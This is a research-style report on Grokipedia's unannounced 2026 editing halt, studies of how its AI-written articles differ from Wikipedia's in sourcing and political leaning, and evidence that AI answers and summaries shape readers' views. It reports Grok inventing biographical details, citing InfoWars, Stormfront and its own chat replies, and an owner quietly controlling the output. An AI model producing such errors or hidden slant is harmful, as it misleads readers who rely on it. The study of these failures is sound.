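In the summer of 2026 DiResta noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. She first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, she and Robertson proposed the dullest edit they could think of, saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Other users had been suggesting the same edit since 13 June, the day after the sale. All the requests stayed in the queue. Gil (2026) found in *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?* that on 6 August the SpaceX article still described the sale as a future event.

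One stuck edit is weak evidence, so the two researchers looked for the pages most likely to change, which meant the popular ones. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its articles, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain the word a user types. Typing "The", for example, brings up the Beatles and Alexander the Great. Robertson took the 10,000 most common words in the titles of 5.9 million articles, searched for each one and collected more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits.

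None of those suggestions had received a decision in the previous three months. Grok approved 12 edits to the ChatGPT article on 24 April, the day they came in, but every later suggestion was still waiting. Decisions had also stopped on the largest political articles, for both parties, and on the page of a second-division football club, so it is hard to argue that Grok was avoiding particular subjects.

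In all, 13,002 suggestions were still in review. People had kept submitting about 216 a week since April, or a little over 3,000 in total. So most of the backlog must have built up before the decisions stopped, and the system had probably been slower than the three-minute median suggests.

Grok might have kept changing articles out of sight after the queue froze, so DiResta and Robertson compared saved copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. They found no changes to the body text. If those pages had been a random sample, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one page in 160 had changed. The sample wasn't random, because it included only pages that the Wayback Machine had saved both before and after that date. But people tend to save pages that get attention, and an active encyclopedia would normally update those first. DiResta told Klonick that the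 Wayback Machine's staff also checked the finding at her request and saw the same thing.

The audit also makes it unlikely that a flood of junk had overwhelmed the system. About 97% of the suggestions carried a tag for factual updates, and before the halt Grok had approved 76.5% of these. The tag doesn't prove that an edit was right, and Grok's approval doesn't either. Still, the system had been handling the suggestions without obvious trouble. (The true approval rate may have been higher, because the March relabelling turned some approvals into rejections.)

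A few very committed volunteers lost the most. Thirteen users had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, more than two fifths of all human suggestions, and the busiest had submitted over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. Some complained on Reddit and X in the weeks after the halt. One wrote that a company employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. People with inaccurate biographies also lost their only way to get them corrected through the site. DiResta had used it to dispute a passage in her biography about her handling of 22 million tweets.

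Outsiders can detect a halt in updates more easily than a new instruction, because anyone can see stale pages. Even so, it took more than three months, two specialists and a third-party archive to establish that the entire encyclopedia had stopped updating. DiResta thinks the failure to announce the halt was worse than the halt itself, because readers and other AI systems kept treating the site as current. A notice on the front page would have solved most of that problem, even if no law required one.

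### The return in September

Grokipedia began updating again in late September 2026. Monakhova (2026) reported on the Russian business site RB.ru on 30 September that Grok had already checked the articles on Barack Obama and Elon Musk (*Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*). Grokipedia also got a more colourful homepage, which seemed to feature the Musk article every time Adair looked.

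Otherwise the improvement was modest. In November, Adair still found many articles out of date and the site less open than Wikipedia about its edits, and still described the halt as mysterious.

Featuring the owner's biography on the homepage is one of the few editorial choices on the site that any visitor can check. If it appears there every time, somebody probably chose it or wrote a rule that picks it. This is minor self-promotion, and we can't infer from it who chose the words in the article.

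### Control and intent

Between January and September 2026, Grokipedia lost its public feed, went through a mass rewrite, had part of its edit log relabelled and stopped updating for five months. Nobody outside the company had a say in these changes, and the company gave readers no notice. These events leave little doubt that the company controls Grokipedia, and they are good evidence that an owner can alter an AI-written source with little effort and out of public view.

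There is much less evidence about motive. Neglect could explain the halt as well as a deliberate plan could. Musk, who used to promote Grokipedia constantly, had not posted about it since February, the month SpaceX bought xAI. The freeze also left the SpaceX article out of date just after the company had sold shares to the public, which Musk had no obvious reason to want.

Some details suggest that engineers stopped the system on purpose. Grok's own suggestions, which made up 57.8% of all those in the audit, tailed off in stages between March and mid-April, before the decisions ended. A team could have been shutting down one component after another to prepare a new version, and the return in September makes this more plausible than it was in August. It could equally have been an unattended system breaking down piece by piece. Even if engineers did plan a rebuild, that is an ordinary engineering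 decision and wouldn't show that anybody wanted to mislead readers.

The company didn't respond when The Verge asked about the findings, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. DiResta didn't ask, because the company had answered her previous three emails with poop emojis. Grok told a user on X that no edits had gone through since April while the model was being reworked. A chatbot's reply is a poor substitute for a statement from the people who run it, and DiResta suspected that Grok was only repeating the news coverage of her own article.

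To prove intent, researchers would need something like the July 2025 exchange over fertility rates, in which Musk publicly objected to an answer and it changed the next day. No comparable case involving a Grokipedia article has come to light. A leaked instruction would also be evidence of intent, as would edit logs showing that Grok accepted flattering changes to articles about Musk's companies more readily than equally well-sourced changes to articles about their competitors. Neither the Tow Center nor DiResta and Robertson report making that comparison, though the logs they collected might be enough for a first attempt.

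## How does Grokipedia's text differ from Wikipedia's?

Outsiders can't read the instructions behind Grokipedia, but they can compare its articles with Wikipedia's. At launch, Grokipedia copied much of Wikipedia closely and rewrote the rest, especially on contested subjects. The rewritten articles are longer and harder to read, cite different kinds of sources, and on average lean somewhat further right. But in the largest study of their news sources, both encyclopedias lean left. The large comparisons don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

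### Copies and rewrites

Triedman and Mantzarlis measured the launch version's similarity to Wikipedia with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so passages that make similar points get similar numbers. The 56% of articles that carried Wikipedia's licence notice scored 90% on average, and the rest scored 77%. These scores measure similarity of meaning, not the share of matching words. Two independently written articles about the same power station would probably have fairly similar embeddings, so an article could score 77% even if it had been thoroughly rewritten.

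Grokipedia copied some text from Wikipedia without crediting it. For example, the opening of its article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

The pages edited most heavily on Wikipedia differ more from their Grokipedia versions. In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) looked for the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia pages on Grokipedia in November 2025 and found 17,790. The pairs fell into two distinct groups, with 34% nearly the same and 66% substantially rewritten. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93.1% of 2,056 articles in Wikipedia's category of controversial topics had no licence notice on Grokipedia. Pages on biology, computing and sport were more likely to have one.

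The rewritten articles in Mohammadi and Yasseri's sample averaged 8,983 words, compared with 6,915 for the Wikipedia originals. On a standard readability formula, the originals scored at an American high-school level and the rewrites at about the level of the end of university. The near-copies were about as long and as readable as Wikipedia's versions.

Grok usually kept Wikipedia's account of events but changed how it was told. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* mapped who does what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found largely similar maps for the two encyclopedias. It also compared the tone of the articles' opening sections and found changes in praise and in the language of conflict on some topics. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's articles are closest to Wikipedia's at the start and differ more further down, so the tone comparison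 may underestimate the change.

Much of this describes an earlier version of Grokipedia. *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions* (Batzdorfer and Tölkes, 2026) tracked 1,387 articles on American and German cities. In October 2025, 174 of them carried the Wikipedia notice. By 8 December, after the release of version 0.2, none did, and the text of those articles had changed enough to suggest that Grok had written them from scratch. The 56% figure therefore applies only to the launch. Articles on 1,394 politicians also shrank, from an average of about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026).

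### Twice as many citations, or fewer

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia. But in September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and found that Grokipedia had fewer, with an average of 257.5 citations per article compared with Wikipedia's 336.7.

Grokipedia has fewer citations per thousand words than Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 21.8 on Grokipedia and 34.0 on Wikipedia, and Mohammadi and Yasseri found 20 and 35. Longer articles could explain how Grokipedia has a higher total despite this lower rate, but they can't be the whole explanation, because among the most-revised articles its total is lower too.

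Differences between the samples explain the rest. The 2.6 million poorly rated citations in the launch version were 6% of the total, so Grokipedia had about 43 million citations, or 49 per article, and the matching Wikipedia articles must have had about 25 each. Grok adds about 21 citations per thousand words, almost regardless of the subject, so an article of a few thousand words exceeds 25. But it can't exceed Wikipedia's count on pages such as the biographies of Lenin and Stalin, where editors have built up hundreds of citations over two decades. Grokipedia therefore has more citations than Wikipedia mainly where Wikipedia has few.

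The difference in versions probably matters less, because Mohammadi and Yasseri had already found the low rate of references in November 2025. Padding isn't the only cause of that rate, because Grokipedia's near-copies were about as long as the originals but had 21 references per thousand words, compared with 34 on Wikipedia.

The same studies counted academic sources differently, and their results seem to disagree. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had a language model classify each cited work, whatever website hosted it, and found that academic works supply about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's editors often link to scholarly books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, or cite them without a link, and a count of academic websites misses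 these citations.

The second method is the better guide for heavily edited articles. It shows that Grokipedia cites proportionally less scholarship than Wikipedia in every broad subject area, with the widest gap in history and society (14% against 36%). Think tanks and advocacy groups have 2.7 times the share of citations they have on Wikipedia, and user-generated material such as posts and personal blogs has 4.9 times. A second model classified about 18% of a test sample differently from the first, and people often disagreed about those citations too. These disagreements make the line between news and opinion uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for such a large gap in academic sources.

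### Who decides which sources are unreliable

Counts of "unreliable" sources usually rely on Wikipedia's own list, which records its editors' conclusions about 880 websites after repeated arguments. Sites rated "generally unreliable" on that list supplied 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations at launch and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. But Musk complains that Wikipedia trusts the wrong sources, and the list can't settle that dispute because an encyclopedia that corrected a real bias in it would score badly. Larry Sanger, the Wikipedia co-founder who became one of its main critics, argues that the list is wrong about particular outlets. DiResta reports his case for treating *The Epoch Times*, a right-wing newspaper, as reliable.

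Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used scores that other researchers had built by combining several sets of expert ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The lowest-rated sites received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share on Wikipedia. These scores are better evidence because they don't depend on Wikipedia's editors, but someone who distrusts the established press may also distrust the experts who rate it. Neither measure covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite.

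Grokipedia's most notorious citations are to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which it cited 42 times at launch, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, which it cited 34 times. The matching Wikipedia articles cited neither. These citations are among Grokipedia's rarest, with Stormfront accounting for about one in a million. They are almost no guide to a typical article, but they suggest that nothing stopped Grok from citing such sites.

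How an article uses a source also matters. An encyclopedia may need to cite InfoWars to show what InfoWars claimed, but Grokipedia cited it to support a statement of its own in an article on the "Clinton body count". Indicator, an outlet that covers online deception, describes this as a conspiracy theory that falsely links Bill and Hillary Clinton to several deaths. Grokipedia's article cited InfoWars for the statement that lists of such deaths drew on "public records and witness accounts".

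Some bad sourcing is easy to recognise without rating any outlet. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations between X users and Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, and the opening section of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article then cited the reply. A chatbot's answer is poor support for an article written by the same family of models. Sanger is a prominent critic of Wikipedia's source ratings, but his review *Grokipedia* also traced several inaccuracies in the launch version to bad sources.

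### Political leaning in the sources

One way to measure an article's politics is to score the news outlets it cites. Mohammadi and Yasseri used published scores based on who shares each outlet on social media. They averaged the scores for each article, then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's.

The near-copies showed little change. The rewritten articles shifted to the right on average, though many individual articles moved left. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), an earlier version of the research, rates news sources on a scale from 100% left to 100% right. The sources in the rewritten group averaged 31% left on Wikipedia and 25% left on Grokipedia, so Grokipedia's still leaned left overall, but somewhat less.

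Politics, geography, history, business and religion were among the subjects where Grokipedia's text differed most from Wikipedia's. The biggest shifts in sources were in religion, history, and literature and art; politics was not among them.

Outlet scores also cover only news, and journalism made up just 31% of Grokipedia's citations in the sample that Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied. A shift from university presses to partisan think tanks wouldn't change the scores. The scores also don't reflect how an article uses a source. An article that cites the *New York Times* for a senator's achievements would get the same score as one that cites it for the senator's indictment.

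### Political leaning in the text

The other approach is to have a language model read and rate the article, taking wording and emphasis into account. Vlahos and colleagues collected biographies of 1,394 members of governments around the world on 26 March 2026, twelve days after Grokipedia's apparent mass rewrite. They asked four models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) to rate each biography on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. They took the positions of the politicians' parties from a database compiled by political scientists, to avoid relying on a model's view of who is left-wing.

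Across the four models, 39% of ratings indicated bias in Grokipedia and 29.7% indicated it in Wikipedia. In both encyclopedias, the bias was more often favourable than hostile. Grokipedia described politicians from economically right-wing parties more favourably and those from parties that support LGBT equality less favourably, while Wikipedia described the latter slightly more favourably. Grokipedia also favoured politicians from parties with a strong commitment to free elections, which simple right-wing bias doesn't explain. Most of these effects were small. The strongest was for economics, where politicians from a party one standard deviation further right scored about a fifth of a point higher on the five-point scale.

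DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the headline percentages depend heavily on which models did the rating. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more secure, because all four models rated Grokipedia as more biased. Even Grok did, but the difference in its ratings was only 0.04 of a point, which is weak evidence on its own.

Nobody has yet compared these ratings with human judgements. The researchers gave the models a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but when they removed the definition for a test sample, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The models might still favour Wikipedia even without the definition, because they learn from it during training and may treat its tone as the normal way to write about a politician, and any departure from it as bias.

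The newest study, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026), suggests that Grokipedia's slant depends on the politician being described, so "further right" is too simple a description. It compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians in February and November 2026, estimating how conservative the author of each seemed. Grokipedia's apparent author was more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the author seemed more conservative the more conservative the politician was, and this effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. As a result, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians seemed further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative seemed further right.

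This partly conflicts with Vlahos and colleagues' finding that Grokipedia is harsher to social liberals. The two studies measured different things, and one covered the world while the other covered the United States. But both found that a politician's ideology affects the biography more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Grok might be repeating more of what politicians and their supporters publish about themselves, though neither study tested this.

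| Study | Pages compared | Date of Grokipedia text | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | 883,858, nearly the whole site | October 2025 | Similarity of meaning; ratings of cited websites | 56% under Wikipedia's licence; more poorly rated sources |
| *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* | Articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories | Launch version | Who does what to whom; tone of openings | Similar stories; changes of tone on some topics |
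| Mohammadi and Yasseri | 17,790 heavily edited pages | November 2025 | Similarity; leaning of cited news outlets | 66% rewritten, with a modest average shift to the right |
| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 members of governments | March 2026 | Ratings by four language models | More bias on Grokipedia, favouring the economic right |
| Mehdizadeh and colleagues | 1,000 heavily revised pages | September 2026 | Type of each cited work | Fewer citations and less scholarship |
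| Posztos | 1,614 US politicians | February and November 2026 | How conservative the author seems | Both ends of the spectrum move outwards |

Together, the studies support a modest average shift to the right, mostly in rewritten articles on politics, religion, history and culture. There is less evidence that Grokipedia's text still leans left overall. That evidence comes from the outlet scores and from a study by Eibl and colleagues, which Vlahos and colleagues summarise. The Eibl study used a language model to score the framing of six pairs of articles, far too few to represent an encyclopedia. All these comparisons use Wikipedia as the baseline, so a shift to the right could make an article more balanced or less.

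### What the differences say about intent

Mantzarlis, writing in Indicator, thinks Grokipedia's choice of sources and treatment of sensitive topics are significant editorial decisions that support the view that it is propaganda for Musk. Some passages fit that reading. Wikipedia's article on masculism, a movement for men's rights, cites many scholars who consider it anti-feminist or misogynist, whereas Grokipedia's article says the movement's core claims rest on "verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone". Triedman and Mantzarlis say their examples are too few to be more than suggestive.

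Posztos tested more directly whether Grokipedia serves Musk's political interests, and found no extra bias in the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC spent money. This is evidence against favouritism towards politicians Musk backed, but it doesn't rule out a general instruction to challenge left-wing accounts, which would affect other politicians too. Vlahos and colleagues also leave open whether the patterns they found come from Grok's training or its instructions.

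### Errors and merits

Similarity scores are a poor guide to accuracy. Changing "convicted" to "acquitted" would reverse the meaning of a sentence but hardly alter an article's score, and a perfect copy would keep all of Wikipedia's mistakes. Citation counts don't help much either, because a cited source may not support the sentence. A proper comparison would have experts check random statements from both encyclopedias without knowing where they came from, which none of the six studies in the table did.

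Smaller checks by people who know the subject are more informative about errors. Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about his career in journalism, or about one every 175 words. They included an award from Manhattan College that he never won and a statement that PolitiFact began by checking claims in a Tampa mayor's race. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has no errors. At Grokipedia's rate it would have had about four, so its length alone doesn't explain why it has none.

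Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, had a similar experience. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) writes that Grokipedia's article about him got the basic facts of his life right but was full of disinformation, which he blames on a "programming mandate to present a conservative viewpoint". He is well placed to judge the falsehoods, but the mandate is his inference. In *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, a check for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that articles often came almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that Grokipedia's sourcing tended to be weaker where they differed.

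These checks can't give an error rate for the whole site. Adair and Savage looked up their own biographies, and people who find nothing wrong with theirs have less reason to write about it. Both are also journalists who disagree with Musk's view of the press, and Adair founded PolitiFact. Still, anyone can check their factual claims, such as whether Adair won an award from Manhattan College.

Adair would give Grok's writing a D. Grokipedia's article about him explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and mentions his academic title four times. But he thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article about him dwells on trivial events, underplays more important ones and contains no criticism of his work. He says Grokipedia is good at finding details on obscure web pages, adds context that Wikipedia often lacks, and can bring balance to articles that need it.

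Triedman and Mantzarlis found a case where Grokipedia's rewrite was clearly more useful. Wikipedia covered the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David in a sentence listing her films, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table of her roles.

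## How far does such text spread, and does it change what people believe?

Grokipedia has a tiny audience compared with Wikipedia's, but answer engines have cited it far more often than the size of that audience would suggest. Experiments with other texts show that a search summary or an encyclopedia article can change people's attitudes and decisions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on Grokipedia's articles.

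### Grokipedia's audience

The web traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and ranked it 11,022nd among the world's websites. DiResta and Robertson, who cite these figures in their audit of the site, consider this substantial for something less than a year old. Grokipedia's traffic comes to about 220,000 visits a day, compared with Wikipedia's 508 million daily page views. Even at five page views per visit, Grokipedia would have only about 0.2% of Wikipedia's total.

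Search engines account for little of this traffic. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) estimated in March that they brought Grokipedia about 1.3 million page views a month, compared with 2.1 billion for Wikipedia. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search engine data. The company's figures are rough because it estimates traffic from a site's position in search results, without access to the site's own records.

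Grokipedia's search traffic then fell sharply. *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* (2026), a reading of Ahrefs data by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, reports that traffic rose from about 64,000 visits in November 2025 to 1.16 million in February 2026, then fell below 210,000 in April. Law noticed a fall to half the peak by 3 March, so the two accounts differ on when the decline began but agree that it was steep. Between February and April, the number of search terms for which Grokipedia appeared in Google's top three results fell from about 24,000 to 7,000.

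Stan Ventures thinks Google demoted all of Grokipedia under its rules against low-value pages. That would explain why the site fell at every level of the rankings at once, though it is only an inference from that pattern. The halt in editing can't have been the cause, because it began on 24 April, after most of the fall.

Grokipedia's own counter shows much higher traffic than Similarweb's estimate. DiResta and Robertson found that it had recorded over 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama since October 2025, and 16 million of the article on Musk. That is nearly 300,000 views a day for the Obama article alone, more than Similarweb estimated for the entire site in June.

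Automated traffic is probably the main reason the figures conflict. Search engines, AI companies and researchers run programs that load web pages, and a simple counter records each load as a view. Similarweb, by contrast, tries to estimate visits by people. A single program that kept reloading the Obama article could produce a total like this, and it is hard to see why human visitors to Musk's encyclopedia would be five times as interested in Obama as in Musk. The articles on the Beatles and Alexander the Great, among the site's most popular, have about 4.7 million views each.

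Similarweb works from samples, so it may also have missed some real readers. The company behind Grokipedia could settle the question by publishing separate counts for people and programs, as the Wikimedia Foundation does for Wikipedia. Until then, the 83 million views are poor evidence of human readership. They may be better evidence that programs are retrieving Grokipedia's text, which could matter more because programs can pass it on to people who have never visited the site.

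### From an encyclopedia page to a chatbot's answer

An encyclopedia article usually reaches a chatbot's users through search. A program copies the article into a search index, where it competes with other pages on the same subject. When someone asks a question, the answer engine turns it into one or more searches, often adding related questions the person didn't ask (engineers call this fan-out). It then selects some of the pages it finds for the model to use. An article can drop out at any of these stages.

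A high position in Google's results helps a page get cited by AI tools, but it isn't essential. An Ahrefs study described in DesignRush's *Only 38% of Google AI Overview Citations Come From Top 10 Pages* found that most of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries come from outside the first ten results. ChatGPT depends on Google's rankings even less. According to eMarketer's *AI citations leave top search rankings behind as YouTube gains influence*, 28.3% of ChatGPT's 1,000 most-cited pages don't rank in Google search at all. So a site that Google has demoted can still reach ChatGPT's users.

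Law's figures for Grokipedia fit this. When it appears in Google's results, its average position is about 41st, compared with 12th for Wikipedia, and AI Overviews seldom cited it. Most citations of Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. In February the Columbia Journalism Review noted that ChatGPT could answer a simple question with information from Grokipedia.

The other route is training, which outsiders can barely trace. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that most of the answers ChatGPT gave to logged-out free users in the United States involved no search. The model wrote those answers from its training, so there was no retrieved page to link to. Grokipedia can have influenced models this way only if developers trained them after it opened, and developers rarely say which websites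 they include in the training data.

### Citations of Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia

The best available measure of how far Grokipedia's text spreads is Law's count of citations in Ahrefs' collection of questions and answers from six AI services. By March 2026, the collection contained 24,914,778 citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, or about 1.4 of Grokipedia for every 100 of Wikipedia.

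Grokipedia's share of AI citations is small, but much larger than its share of search traffic. Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much search traffic as Grokipedia but only 70 times as many AI citations, so relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia did about 23 times better in AI citations than in search traffic. Law concludes that Grokipedia has a relatively strong influence on AI citations for its size and a relatively weak one on people.

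The 1.4% is relative to Wikipedia, and the share of all AI citations would be smaller. Ahrefs also chose the questions in its collection, and they may not match what the public asks. A citation shows that an answer linked to a page, but not that anybody read the answer or that the page changed what the answer said. The count also leaves out any influence through training.

It is also out of date, because Grokipedia lost most of its search traffic after February and its AI citations may have fallen too. Stan Ventures reports that ChatGPT stopped citing Grokipedia by the end of February and that Grokipedia's appearances in AI Overviews fell by 87% from their January peak. But the same analysis dates the first AI Overview citations to 3 October 2025, more than three weeks before Grokipedia opened, so its account of AI citations is unreliable.

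Even a few citations can spread bad information widely. In the podcast with Klonick and colleagues, DiResta pointed out that when ChatGPT cites a Grokipedia article that relies on InfoWars, it in effect passes on InfoWars. The user sees a link to an encyclopedia and would have to open the article and check its footnotes to find the conspiracy site. ChatGPT would be unlikely to present InfoWars itself as a neutral reference.

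Outdated facts can spread in the same way. While editing was halted, Grokipedia still described the actor Vincent Pastore as alive after he had died, and an answer engine that retrieved the article could have repeated the error.

Musk's company also reaches the public through its answer engine, Grok, which may be more important than the encyclopedia. Users of X often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. DiResta said that many of them distrust established fact-checkers but treat Grok as an authority, and she thinks its replies are often "actually not bad". In a study of little-known US government propaganda accounts, she found people asking Grok in Spanish to check those accounts' posts. These users rely on Grok whether or not its replies draw on Grokipedia.

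### How a change in retrieval moves millions of readers

The owner of an answer engine can also change what people read by changing which pages the engine retrieves. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe how AI companies' routine decisions about sources gradually shape public information. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but together they determine what an answer is likely to contain, and outsiders usually can't see or contest them.

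Their main example is Reddit, the discussion site. Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, found that Reddit supplied a steady 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026, one of the largest shares of any site. The share began to fall on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it divides a question into searches. It averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a fall of 86%. The timing suggests that the change in searches was the cause, but nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain.

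Something similar had happened in September 2025, when Reddit's share fell from about 10% to 2%. One theory was that Google had caused the drop. It had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time, which could have hidden lower-ranked Reddit pages from any service that depended on those tools. Semrush, another search-data firm, doubted that this could explain so large a fall and suggested that OpenAI had also deliberately reduced its reliance on Reddit. If the first theory is even partly right, a technical change at Google altered the sources behind another company's answers, which suggests that controlling a search index brings market power.

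Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. Reddit is useful for fixing a dishwasher but a doubtful source on medicine, and citing it less could improve many answers. Southern reports that ChatGPT's American citations later shifted towards government health sites, regulators and research, and away from sites that explain things second-hand. Many readers would welcome that shift. But a company that can change which sources its chatbot cites without telling users can also do so for worse reasons.

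But changing the sources doesn't always change the answer. In a summary of Ahrefs' research, Tamara (2026) reports that Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews had only 13.7% of their cited pages in common but reached the same conclusion 86% of the time. Almost any competent source will give the same answer to a settled question, such as the boiling point of water. Google runs both services, so some of the agreement may also come from similar models. An owner's choice of sources matters most when the sources disagree or when only one or two pages cover a subject.

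Klonick and DiResta extend the idea to training data that only one company can get. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The sale wasn't final when they wrote. It shows that a model can learn from material that no rival or critic will ever see, although these records have little to do with encyclopedias and one airline's emails may not noticeably affect a model.

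### An experiment with AI search summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether such summaries change readers' minds. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 American adults online, matched to the population on age, sex and party. They randomly assigned each person to one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

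Every participant saw a mock page of twelve search results on their topic, in random order. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About 400 people saw only the results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the same twelve results but emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore selected from the facts already on the page and added none.

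Participants then rated the food or practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits gave ratings 0.38 points higher, and those who read about harms gave ratings 0.40 points lower. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. A shift of that size would move someone with an opinion in the middle of the group past about one in ten of the others.

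The effect looks larger from the owner's side, because an owner chooses between slants. The average ratings of the two groups that saw opposite summaries were almost 0.8 of a point apart. The researchers produced those summaries from the same facts with the same model, changing only the instruction they gave it.

The summaries also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but less consistently. Summaries of harms shifted both by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, while summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on either. The difference between their effects was too uncertain to show that summaries of harms persuade better.

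A summary at the top of the page changed people's attitudes more than the same summary in the middle, but the difference was clear only for harms, where it was about a quarter of a point. Moving the summary had no detectable effect on intentions or support for policies. Google puts its AI Overviews at the top, and these results suggest that moving them down the page would remove only part of their influence.

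Xu and colleagues also found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI. The first result is relevant to reference works because people mostly use them to look up things they don't know. But prior knowledge made much less difference for summaries of harms, so knowing about a topic doesn't always make readers less susceptible.

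The experiment has important limits. Participants hadn't chosen the topic and couldn't click on anything. The websites in the results were invented, so participants had no familiar source, such as the Centers for Disease Control, to weigh against the summary. This may have made the summary more influential than it would be in real life. The median participant finished in under five minutes, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. The study measured attitudes, which are different from beliefs about facts. A reader could accept that raw milk sometimes carries dangerous bacteria and still think it worth drinking.

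### Field experiments with Wikipedia

Experiments on Wikipedia itself avoid some of these problems because they measure what people do in their ordinary lives. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) studied the site's influence on professional scientists. The two researchers had PhD students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover. In January 2015, the researchers put a randomly chosen half online and kept the rest back for comparison (Zastrow, 2017, *Nature*).

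The new articles drew more than 2 million views in about two years. The researchers then searched 50 leading chemistry journals and found that language resembling the published articles became more common in later papers than language resembling the articles they had held back. In an early version of the study, Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 830 words in related papers. In a later version, they reported that an average new chemistry article changed hundreds of papers. Scientific papers listed as references in Wikipedia also received more citations afterward.

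Almost none of this influence is visible in footnotes. Thompson and Hanley cite earlier research which found that only 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia directly. Scientists may be embarrassed to cite an encyclopedia, or may think a fact is too well known to need a citation. If an owner slanted the articles that specialists read, we couldn't trace the effect by counting citations.

Similar wording is limited evidence of changed beliefs, because a chemist can pick up a phrase without changing their mind. The trial was also small, and it produced a result only where the articles had readers. Science News' *Wikipedia has become a science reference source* reports that new articles on econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, got one-thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles, too few for any conclusion. Most of Grokipedia's pages also have few readers or none, since DiResta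 and Robertson found that millions of them had no recorded views. The effect on chemistry was stronger in papers from poorer countries, perhaps because scientists there have less access to subscription journals.

Thompson later ran a similar trial on judges with Flanagan and other colleagues, reported in *Trial by Internet* (2022). Law students wrote Wikipedia articles on more than 150 Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers again published a random half. Courts cited the decisions with published articles over 20% more often than the others. The increase came mainly from the High Court, a lower court with a heavy caseload. The wording of judgments also showed signs of the articles' influence. This supports Hadshar's view that influence over a small professional group can matter more than influence over casual readers, because a judgment affects people who never saw the article.

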